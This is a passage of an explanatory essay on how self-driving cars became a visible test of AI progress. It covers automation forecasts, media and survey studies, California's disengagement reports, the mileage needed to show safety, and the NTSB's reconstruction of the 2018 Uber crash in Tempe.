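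The most impressive result was that the network had learned to detect the outline of a road, although nobody had labelled road edges for it. The outline was visible when the team displayed the activity of the network's early layers for a picture of an unpaved road, while a picture of a forest produced mostly noise. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that a network could learn "the entire task of lane and road following", and asked for more work on making the network robust and verifying its robustness.

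According to NVIDIA, a later version, PilotNet, could steer for about 500 km on highways before a human had to take over. By then the company suggested using it as one layer in a system with other sensors and maps. The 2016 experiment provided good evidence that a network could learn to keep to a lane, but only weak evidence about the rest of driving. Since staying in a lane is most of what a passenger sees a driver do, people watching a video of the car could easily conclude that the network had learned to drive.

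### Lives and jobs

People also cared about driving because they could see that self-driving cars might save lives or take them. Frey and Osborne thought software might be safer than human drivers, because it could look forwards and backwards at once and would never get distracted. In AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the Stanford panel also listed safer driving first among AI's potential benefits. Anyone could understand a claim about road deaths, which governments already counted for human drivers. The danger was just as easy to understand. The Uber car killed a woman who had never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a bad translation mostly troubles the person who asked for it.

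The threat to jobs was also easy to see. The Stanford panel expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term, but it named taxi and truck driving as work in which AI was poised to replace people. A taxi driver could picture a self-driving taxi more easily than most workers could work out which of their tasks a computer might take over.

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they marked 70 of the occupations 1 if they believed computers could do all of the tasks involved, given enough data, and 0 if not. They also took nine ratings for each occupation from a US Labor Department database, including manual dexterity, cramped working conditions, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They then fitted a statistical model to the ratings and marks for the 70 occupations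 and used it to calculate probabilities for all 702.

| Occupation | Probability | Marked by hand beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | Yes, as automatable |
| School bus drivers | 0.89 | No |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | No |
| Delivery drivers | 0.69 | Yes, as automatable |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 0.67 | Yes, as automatable |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | No |
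| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | No |

The taxi figure partly reflects the researchers' own opinion, since they had marked taxi driving as automatable before running the model. The model's results still differed from their opinions, because it lowered delivery and bus drivers to below 0.7, the line above which Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk. The researchers did not mark heavy-truck driving themselves, but that figure is weak for another reason: none of the nine ratings measures how much harm a mistake can do or how many unusual situations a worker must handle. An occupation scores as easy to automate if it needs little originality, persuasion or caring for others, even though such a job can still be very hard for a machine to do safely.

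"The Future of Employment" estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". It explicitly did not predict how many jobs would actually disappear, since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed Frey and Osborne's research programme, announced that December that a White House report on AI and the economy had cited their work. The supercomputing site TOP500 highlighted the report's estimate that self-driving vehicles could threaten the jobs of 2.2 to 3.1 million American drivers. It also noted that overall estimates varied widely, since the report cited both Frey and Osborne's 47% and an OECD figure of only about 9% of jobs at risk of disappearing entirely. The total was in serious dispute, but even the Stanford panel, which generally expected AI to replace tasks before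 jobs, made an exception for drivers.

### A forecast about public opinion

For AI100's first report, published in September 2016, 17 panel members looked at eight areas of city life, including healthcare, education and entertainment. They called transportation "a prime example" of how unevenly AI was advancing, because AI had spread there so fast. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Transportation (Annotated)*, wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and might arrive so suddenly that the public would need time to adjust. They expected transport to be among the first areas in which ordinary people had to trust an AI system with a critical task. They also thought it would strongly influence how people saw AI, because it would be most people's first encounter with AI in physical form.

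The distinguished panel was not an independent check on the economists. Its members included Brynjolfsson, who had been using Google's car as evidence of rapid progress for several years, and Astro Teller, the head of X, the laboratory that then housed Google's car project. It is more surprising that Brooks signed the report, given how sceptical he soon became in public. His signature is weak evidence that he expected the cars soon, because a joint report doesn't show what each member would have written alone.

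The panel's prediction that self-driving cars would shape public opinion of AI did not depend on their arriving soon. Cars that were late or crashed could shape that opinion just as strongly as cars that worked. This makes the prediction about opinion more useful than the mistaken one about timing, although it was still only a prediction.

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) stresses that AI systems are specialised and that each application "requires years of focused research". If so, the success or failure of self-driving cars would reveal little about AI in hospitals or schools. The AI100 panel still expected the public to judge AI largely by self-driving cars.

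### Go, voice assistants and translation

AI had other showcases in these years, and some of them were doing better than the cars. Each lacked something that driving had.

| Task | Familiar to most people? | Physical presence? | Clear pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Not outside East Asia | No | Yes: beat a champion |
| Voice assistants | Yes | Only a phone or a speaker | No |
| Translation | Yes | No | No |
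| Driving | Yes | Yes | Apparently: nobody at the wheel |

Go had the clearest result. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Like chess before it, Go allowed little argument about who had won. But many people in Europe and America had never played it, so they had to take the experts' word that the victory was remarkable, and it changed nothing in their own lives.

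A quiz show was more accessible, and IBM's Watson won the American programme *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with more than three times the money of its nearest human rival. But even that victory was open to dispute. Doug Laney, a reader commenting on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, complained that Watson received the clues as text and had an electronic advantage on the buzzer.

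Voice assistants were much more familiar than driverless cars. The Stanford panel pointed out that by 2016 deep learning had made speech recognition practical on phones and in kitchens, and millions of people were using it well before they could ride in a driverless car. But there was no agreed standard for when an assistant had succeeded. When Levy and Murnane asked Apple's Siri whether a dog could jump over a house, it returned a list of kennels. A four-year-old would have done better, but the mistake was funny and harmless, and Siri could reliably report a basketball score, so users could learn which questions to avoid.

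Translation had long been a test of AI, and researchers could measure its quality. Google compared its software's output with United Nations documents that experts had already translated into six languages. Such a comparison shows whether a system is improving, but not when it is good enough. Businesses could decide that for themselves. In a trial of GeoFluent, a translation service for customer-support chats, about 90% of the customers and employees found the messages useful, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee judged that sufficient for business. By contrast, NVIDIA's car steered itself 98% of the time but was still far from ready to drive without a human.

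Driving seemed to have what the other tasks lacked. Most adults knew what it involved, the cars shared the streets with them, and an empty driver's seat looked like clear proof of success, though later arguments about service areas and remote helpers showed that success was much harder to define. AlphaGo's match was over in a week, but driving remained unsolved, so each new launch date gave journalists another occasion to ask how AI was doing.

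## Did news coverage make driverless cars the face of AI?

By the late 2010s, newspapers and their readers readily connected self-driving cars with AI, though the cars were probably never the main public example of it. News coverage seldom explained how the cars worked or how much of the driving they did, so readers had little basis for judging AI progress by them.

### Two headlines about 2020

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes two headlines that stated forecasts as facts, without mentioning that the dates depended on companies keeping their promises. The Guardian wrote in 2015, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver", and Business Insider wrote in 2016, "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020".

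Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, counts both among the predictions that failed. The Guardian's plainly failed, because a permanent back-seat driver never has to take the wheel, and in 2020 only Waymo's passengers in a small area near Phoenix could travel that way.

Business Insider's forecast of ten million self-driving cars by 2020 used a very loose definition. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road by 2020*, it counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti were already selling cars with such features. Business Insider expected the first fully autonomous cars in 2019, with a human still at the wheel for legal reasons, and expected cars with no driver at all to make up very little of the ten million. The Drive's writer put a drawn-out swearword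 under the headline but, after explaining the definition, decided that the projections "don't seem unreasonable".

Business Insider's forecast came true by a wide margin on its own definition, which was close to level 2 automation. *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021), from the market research company Canalys, put worldwide sales of cars with level 2 features at 11.2 million in 2020, up 78% on the year before, which implies about 6.3 million in 2019. Canalys also warned carmakers to tell customers that "these are not self-driving cars".

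The ten million figure was repeated more widely than the definition behind it. In February 2017, the World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* repeated the figure and added that "a lot of development still needs to happen", even though the definition included features already on sale. In 2021, Mitchell listed the forecast as a failure without mentioning what it had counted. She was right about the headline, which is probably all that most people saw.

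Mitchell chose these headlines to illustrate overconfidence, so they reveal little about ordinary coverage. For that, someone has to read a few hundred articles.

### What German newspapers left out

Three communication researchers looked for the term "autonomous driving" in German news coverage from May 2017 to October 2018. They searched the newspapers Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Süddeutsche Zeitung and the news sites of Der Spiegel, Bild and Die Zeit. After excluding advertisements and articles that mentioned the subject only in passing, they had 359 articles. The search period includes the fatal Uber crash and the summer when journalists were discussing an AI winter.

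The researchers scored each article for detail on a scale from 0 to 1. An article earned points for stating how automated the car was, by naming a classification system, giving a level, using an official term or describing in ordinary words who did what. It could also earn points for covering road tests, possible uses, scientific sources or how the technology worked, and for including relevant pictures. The average score was 0.27, and longer articles scored no higher than short ones.

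It's hard to know how bad 0.27 is. The researchers chose the items themselves, had no comparable study of driving to set the result against, and did not check whether the details were correct. A report on a new traffic law may not need to explain lidar. The separate counts are easier to interpret:

| What the article included | Share of the 359 articles |
|---|---|
| A description in ordinary words of how automated the car was | 50% |
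| An official term, such as "high automation" | 22% |
| A numbered level, usually level 3 | About 10% |
| A named classification system | Two articles |
| No indication of how automated the car was | 42% |
| No explanation of how the system worked | 71% |

Journalists also used 350 expressions for the vehicles and their abilities, including "robot", "semi-autonomous" and a German coinage meaning "self-steering car". Even the official terms could mislead, because "high automation" meant a lower degree on the German scales than on SAE's. The problem predated 2017. An earlier analysis sorted 540 German newspaper and magazine articles from 2014 to 2017 into five groups, and in four of them between a third and a half of the articles gave no degree of automation.

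About half of the 359 articles named a use for the technology. The most common was the robotaxi, which appeared in 25% of articles, ahead of private cars at 15% and public transport at 13%. Readers therefore heard a good deal about driverless taxis at a time when the automated features they could buy needed a driver.

Readers could easily have taken three crashes in early 2018 for failures of one technology if they saw them all under the heading "autonomous driving", with no mention of levels of automation. In January, a Tesla with automated driving functions hit a parked fire engine. In March, an Uber test car and another Tesla were involved in fatal crashes five days apart. Tesla's system was only driver assistance, so its crashes raise questions about the driver's attention and how Tesla had described the feature. Uber was testing software that was meant to do the driving, so its crash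 was much closer to a test of a self-driving car.

The same confusion could also make self-driving technology look more advanced than it was. A car that holds its lane on a motorway while the driver's hands are in the air looks like an early robotaxi to a reader who doesn't know it has only level 2 driver assistance. Readers could therefore mistake both good and bad news about driver assistance for news about self-driving cars.

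The researchers judged 70% of headlines and 74% of articles to be neutral in tone. The other headlines leaned negative while the other articles leaned positive, so people who only skimmed the headlines got a gloomier impression. Articles contained more arguments for optimism than for pessimism, with 59% mentioning at least one opportunity and 35% at least one risk. Safety was the most common subject among both the opportunities and the risks. Articles about traffic were the most hopeful, while those about ethics and safety focused on risks and obstacles.

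Crashes changed the tone of coverage more than its arguments. The number of articles showed no overall trend, but it rose in September 2017 and in January and March 2018, and the researchers attributed these increases to accidents. In the two weeks after an accident, headlines became more negative, and so did the articles, though to a lesser extent. The association between accidents and tone was modest, at 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for articles on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The balance of optimistic and pessimistic arguments stayed about the same, and the articles were slightly more detailed than usual.

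This only weakly supports the idea that newspapers presented driving as a test of AI. They mentioned the law more than any other obstacle, in 16% of articles, and readers can hardly judge whether a delay reflects badly on deep learning if the article never explains how the car works. But the researchers didn't record how often the articles mentioned AI. Looking for the cars in news about AI helps show how closely journalists linked the two subjects.

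### How much of the AI news was about cars?

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, extracted some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They paid online workers to judge whether each paragraph was about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears it expressed. They also looked at which subject keywords the newspaper attached to AI articles in each period.

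Their measure was mutual information, or how much the presence of a keyword helps predict whether an article mentions AI. In their example, the keyword "space" might appear 80 times in five years, 25 of them in connection with AI. It would score highly even though most of its uses were unrelated to AI, because AI came up so rarely in the rest of the newspaper.

Chess was one of the keywords strongly linked to AI in the late 1990s, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Search engines appeared in the list for 2005 to 2009, and "driverless vehicles" in the list for 2010 to 2015. By then, a Times article about self-driving cars was much more likely than an average article to mention AI. A 2016 Times article reported that US regulators might count "the artificial intelligence system piloting a self-driving Google car" as the car's legal driver.

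Cars could be strongly linked to AI without taking up much of the AI coverage. A keyword could enter the published sample if it ranked among the top 50 for its period and appeared with as few as two AI articles. "Driverless vehicles" was on the same list as empathy, quantum computing, prostheses and doomsday. Fast and Horvitz had counted transport among the hopes that people attached to AI, but in their abstract they single out healthcare and education as the hopes that had grown.

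They also found that complaints about slow progress in AI were less common by 2016 than in earlier decades. Times journalists had therefore begun to cover self-driving cars as an AI success before the missed deadlines, when their coverage of the field was mostly optimistic.

A later study by two media researchers also covered the years of disappointment. They collected 3,098 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. Software sorted the articles into 14 groups based on their most distinctive words, and the researchers then named the groups. Two people checked a random sample of 210 articles by hand and agreed with the software's grouping 90% of the time.

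One of the 14 groups was "Autonomous Vehicles & Robots", and another covered healthcare. The researchers took these separate groups as a sign that journalists saw both fields as especially important for AI's practical effects. That makes driving a leading application, but equal to healthcare. The other groups included business and finance, government regulation, rivalry with China, weapons, games and entertainment.

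Even this group is an imperfect measure of attention to cars, because it includes robots. It could also miss some articles about cars, since the software put each article in only one group, and a piece on Uber's finances might well have been grouped under business. Search terms are also imprecise. The European Commission's research centre, JRC (2026), analysed 2,921 articles from EU news sites for a report on autonomous vehicles, but only 1,376 referred directly to autonomous driving.

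The four outlets published nearly four times as many articles about AI in 2015 as in 2010, and the number kept rising until it peaked in 2018. Writers who worried in 2018 about late robotaxis and an AI winter therefore had readers who were already reading a lot about AI. The cars may have contributed to the peak, but so did many other subjects. Articles about the regulation of AI, for example, rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

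*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles that mentioned AI, published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. The main topic was business in 35.1% of the articles, science and technology in 23.6%, and politics and policy in 12%. The study had no category for transport, so an article about a self-driving car could fall under any of these topics.

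Their other findings help explain how the cars got into AI news so easily. In 61% of the articles, journalists presented AI through a particular event or example, such as a product launch, rather than as a general development. They quoted people from companies in 65% of articles and scientists in only 29%. A carmaker announcing a launch date gave them both an event and a company source. Researchers' doubts about the date came with no company source, and with no event unless something had just gone wrong. Chuan and colleagues did not test this explanation on articles about cars, but it fits the way executives' launch dates became headlines.

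*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, analyzed 818 images from German articles about AI in 2019 and 2022/23. Human figures predominated, despite the common belief that newspapers illustrate the subject with robots.

### What Americans recognised as AI

News coverage is only indirect evidence of what the public thought. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, less than three months after the Uber crash.

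Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each person one of four terms: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. They did not define it. They then showed a list of ten technologies and asked which, if any, used it. All ten used AI or machine learning, so a well-informed person in the AI group could have ticked every box. These are the results for that group, which had roughly 500 people in it:

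| Technology | Share who said it uses AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots that interact with humans | 64% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers, such as Amazon Echo | 55% |
| Drones with no human controller | 54% |
| Google Search | Under 50% |
| Google Translate | Under 50% |
| Facebook photo tagging | Under 50% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | Under 50% |

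A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of at least four percentage points, so the small differences between cars, speakers and drones are not meaningful. Cars were clearly among the technologies that most respondents recognised as AI, but they did not top the list, and 44% of respondents did not select them. Far more Americans had used Google Search than had seen a self-driving car, yet most did not think of search as AI.

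Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the unticked boxes. The dullest is that some people weren't paying attention. Even among those asked about robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% ticked social robots, although both have "robots" in the name. To test this, the researchers used the time each person took over the survey, on the theory that both rushing and dawdling suggest inattention. The median was 13 minutes. The Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that ran the survey, published the resulting equation in an appendix. For a person in the AI group who took $t$ minutes, it predicts

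$$\text{boxes ticked} = 3.58 + 0.14\,t - 0.14\,|t - 13|$$

Someone who finished in 8 minutes would tick about 4.0 boxes, and someone who took 13 would tick about 5.4. Beyond 13 minutes the last two terms cancel out, apart from a constant, so the prediction stays at about 5.4. The lower counts among people who rushed help explain why people ticked so few boxes in total. They do less to explain why people picked the cars more often than Google Translate, since a careless person could skip either.

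Another explanation is that many people knew little about AI. In a 2017 poll that Zhang and Dafoe cite, nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with it. Someone with only a vague idea of AI might tick any technology that sounded futuristic, which in 2018 included driverless cars.

The third explanation is the "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. Zhang and Dafoe point out that 85% of Americans already used products that relied on AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services, and may no longer have thought them special. By this explanation, people would still have thought of self-driving cars as AI because the cars were late and hardly anyone had ridden in one, but would have stopped thinking of translation software that way once it worked well enough to use every day. If so, the public would tend to focus on whatever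 AI could not yet do.

The survey fits this idea only in part. Siri was on millions of phones by 2018, but virtual assistants scored 63%, seven points above the cars. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) offers a better explanation for that result. Surveys around the world suggest that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. Assistants that answer in a human voice fit that view well, as do social robots. A self-driving car doesn't talk or look like a person, but it does a job people are used to seeing a person do. Search results and film recommendations fit less well because they just appear on a screen.

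The Pew Research Center later surveyed Americans about three applications of AI: driverless passenger vehicles, facial recognition by police, and the algorithms social media companies use to find false information. This choice is good evidence that survey researchers considered the cars a prominent example of AI, but it can't show that the public would have named them unprompted.

People can also recognise a technology as AI without using it to judge the rest of AI. To find out whether they judged AI by driverless cars, a pollster would have to ask what they would conclude about AI if the cars arrived late, or compare their expectations of AI before and after a well-publicised failure. Zhang and Dafoe did neither, but two of their other results bear on the question.

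Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate problems that AI might cause, drawn from a list of 13, on how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Multiplying the two average ratings puts the safety of autonomous vehicles fifth, behind surveillance, data privacy, digital manipulation and cyber attacks. They note that the media were covering those four issues widely at the time. If news coverage was shaping Americans' worries about AI, it was leading them to worry at least as much about their data as about driverless cars.

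They also asked how soon machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median answer was a 54% chance by 2028. Piekniewski had published his warning of an AI winter only weeks before, but whatever Americans thought of driverless cars that June, the typical respondent did not expect AI to stall.

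## What could people see on the roads, and what did it show?

In a few American cities, people could watch companies test self-driving cars on ordinary streets. California also made the companies report each year how often the software disengaged or a human had to take over. Few other uses of AI had a public measure like this. But the companies counted in different ways, and they had driven far too few miles to show whether their cars were as safe as human drivers.

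### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Uber set up its self-driving division in Pittsburgh in 2015 and began offering free rides there in September 2016, with an employee at the wheel. It also tested in Toronto, San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs of Tempe and Scottsdale. In November 2017 it stopped carrying passengers to concentrate on development. By March 2018 the Tempe centre had 40 cars and 254 safety drivers, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

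Between September 2016 and the fatal crash in March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, usually from behind, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. Counting who hit whom could make a self-driving car look better than it was, because the car can help cause a rear-end crash by braking unexpectedly. The technology news site The Information reported that Waymo once had this problem because its cars were too cautious.

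Cruise did much of its testing in San Francisco, which few other companies had seriously attempted. *California DMV self driving car disengagement report 2018* quotes Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt's 2017 argument that a minute of testing there was "about as valuable as an hour of testing in the suburbs". A former manager at Waymo and Uber told The Information that Cruise was a "bellwether" for other companies starting to test in cities. The manager was talking about self-driving companies, not about AI progress in general.

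Waymo concentrated on the suburbs of Phoenix. It launched its commercial service there in December 2018 with a few hundred existing test riders and a trained driver in each car. Outside this service, Waymo had authorised some driving in the area with no safety driver. More than a year later the service still had only about 1,500 users, according to *California DMV self driving car disengagement report data*, a news article from February 2020. Waymo's cars also had trouble with unprotected left turns, the manoeuvre in Levy and Murnane's truck-driver example.

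Passers-by could learn little from the cars, because nearly all had a person in the driver's seat and nobody on the pavement could tell whether that person was driving or only watching. Passengers saw more, but an uneventful ride was weak evidence. In 2018 Waymo reported one disengagement for every 11,017 miles in California. At that rate, 99.9% of ten-mile trips would pass without one. A car a hundred times worse would complete about 91% of such trips without a disengagement, so most passengers would have been equally impressed by either car.

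### California's disengagement reports

California began allowing companies to test self-driving cars on public roads in 2014, provided that they reported disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode because the system had detected a failure in its own technology or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

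Each company had to file a report by 1 January, normally covering the twelve months to the end of November. The report listed every disengagement, with the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software or a person had initiated it. It also gave the number of miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, and journalists treated them as exam results. "It's report card time", wrote Davies (2017) in *The Numbers Don’t Lie*, "and everyone is passing." When California DMV (2019) announced the 2018 reports, it warned that they were "not intended to compare one company with another". The 48 reports covered about 2.05 million miles, four times the previous year's total. The table combines figures from Waymo (2019), Smart Cities Dive and Axios' *By the numbers*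 (2019). Apple's mileage comes from its own report.

| Company | Self-driven miles in California | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.2 million | 11,017 |
| Cruise | 447,621 | 5,205 |
| Apple | About 80,000 | 1.1 |

Taken at face value, the figures mean Waymo's cars were twice as good as Cruise's and ten thousand times as good as Apple's. The gap with Apple came largely from how Apple counted disengagements. From April 2017 to June 2018 it counted every handover, including those set off by routine software warnings, and recorded 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. In July 2018 it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation. It then recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The 1.1 in the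 table combines the two periods. Apple's software may have improved that summer, but not enough to explain a six-thousandfold drop in the disengagement rate.

Cruise seems to have used a narrow definition as well. Niedermeyer (2018), in *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up*, counted at least four disengagements that outsiders witnessed in November 2017 but that were missing from Cruise's report. In one, the car stopped behind a taco truck that partly blocked its lane and stayed there until the safety driver steered around the truck. Apparently this did not count as a failure because the car was still calculating how to proceed. None of the four incidents was dangerous, but any passenger would recognise the car's inability to get past the truck as a driving failure.

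The numbers also depended on how cautious the safety drivers were. Companies trained them to take over whenever they felt uncomfortable, so they often took over when nothing was wrong, Brad Templeton wrote in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* on his blog, 4brad. Templeton, who once advised Google's car team, recommended Waymo's practice of replaying each incident in a simulator to see what the car would have done if left alone. The replay might show a needless takeover, a harmless hesitation or a serious collision. The state's total counted all three equally, so a company with nervous safety drivers could look worse than one with reckless drivers.

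Cruise could reasonably object that its city miles were harder than other companies' suburban ones, but there was no agreed way to convert San Francisco miles into Phoenix miles. Vogt's remark doesn't provide one, because it was about how much his engineers learned from each minute.

Publishing the numbers gave companies a reason to make them look good. Vogt had predicted that Cruise would be in "the number one spot" by the end of 2017. The law firm Fenwick argued in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* (2020) that the measure rewarded testing in easy conditions and favoured road miles over more informative simulation. Waymo wrote that it looked for difficult places, where a disengagement was "actually a good thing" because it exposed a problem, but a company that cared only about its ranking would have avoided them.

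The trend within one company is more useful than a comparison between companies, because the definition of a disengagement and the habits of safety drivers probably varied less from year to year within a company than they did between companies. Waymo averaged about 5,100 miles per disengagement in 2016, 5,595 in 2017, 11,017 in 2018 and 13,219 in 2019. That looks like real progress, though most of it came in 2018. The final increase could easily be chance, since Waymo had only about 110 disengagements in each of the last two years. The trend also cannot show how close the cars were to driving without a safety driver, because the reports did not separate the takeovers that prevented a crash from the rest.

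Chris Urmson, by then at Aurora, wrote in early 2020 that disengagement numbers "mean little" without a clear definition, as quoted by MacDailyNews (2020). In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also said the old rule covered every deactivation, even routine ones, though the rule's text covered only failures and safety takeovers. Since the DMV itself read the definition so broadly, it is unsurprising that Apple and Cruise disagreed about it.

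### How many miles would show that the cars were safe?

Deaths are much better defined than disengagements, but they are so rare that they are hard to use for testing a car. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher.

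Suppose the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is $F$. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is no higher than $F$, the clean run must be so long that a fleet with rate $F$ would manage it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{F}$$

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

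By the end of 2018, Waymo had driven about 10 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average about 0.11 deaths over that distance and would have none about 90% of the time. But a fleet ten times as deadly would also have none about a third of the time. Waymo's clean record could therefore have come from cars much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous ones. Before Waymo reached that distance, Paddock had said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*.

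The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Any large fleet would eventually have some fatal crashes, and to measure its death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

A larger fleet would shorten the wait. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that ten thousand cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But the evidence could only come from putting those cars on the road, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety first might never allow that.

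Injuries are easier to study because they are about seventy times as common as deaths. The same formula requires roughly 4 million miles without a reported injury, a distance Waymo could drive by 2018. But test miles were a poor basis for the comparison because safety drivers prevented some of the crashes that the software would have caused, and a robotaxi would have no safety driver.

One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that nobody evaluates a car by its mileage alone. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on the System Safety mailing list, argued in December 2025 that engineers should ask how much road testing adds to the confidence they already have from design reviews and other precautions. This approach is more realistic and could reduce the miles needed. But as the contributor conceded, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence one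 starts with. Outsiders in 2018 had little basis for any starting confidence because the companies held most of the evidence.

In 2026, researchers still could not calculate crash rates from the federal database alone, because regulators had been collecting crash reports since 2021 without the miles driven. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo voluntarily published its mileage, which allowed outsiders to analyse its safety, but other companies did not.

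### The crash in Tempe

Statistically, a single death was no more conclusive than a clean record. A fleet as safe as human drivers would still have about a 10% chance of at least one death in 10 million miles. The Tempe crash is still informative because investigators could reconstruct almost every step of it.

Just before 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 miles an hour. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB pieced together what happened next from the car's own data:

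| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Changed back to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
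| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the safety driver turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The safety driver braked just under a second later.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design made that mistake much worse. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been and treated it as new. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow the lane. Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, however the software classified her.

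The software also was not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuously tracking someone it had already recognised as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalked and trained its safety drivers to watch for them. The drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

The next failure was in the braking. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the safety driver take over. It didn't warn the driver during that second. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

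The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off when it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre found much the same on a test track, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's experimental system was probably worse at this task than the ordinary safety feature it replaced.

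That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up only one second before it. The street lighting was adequate, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

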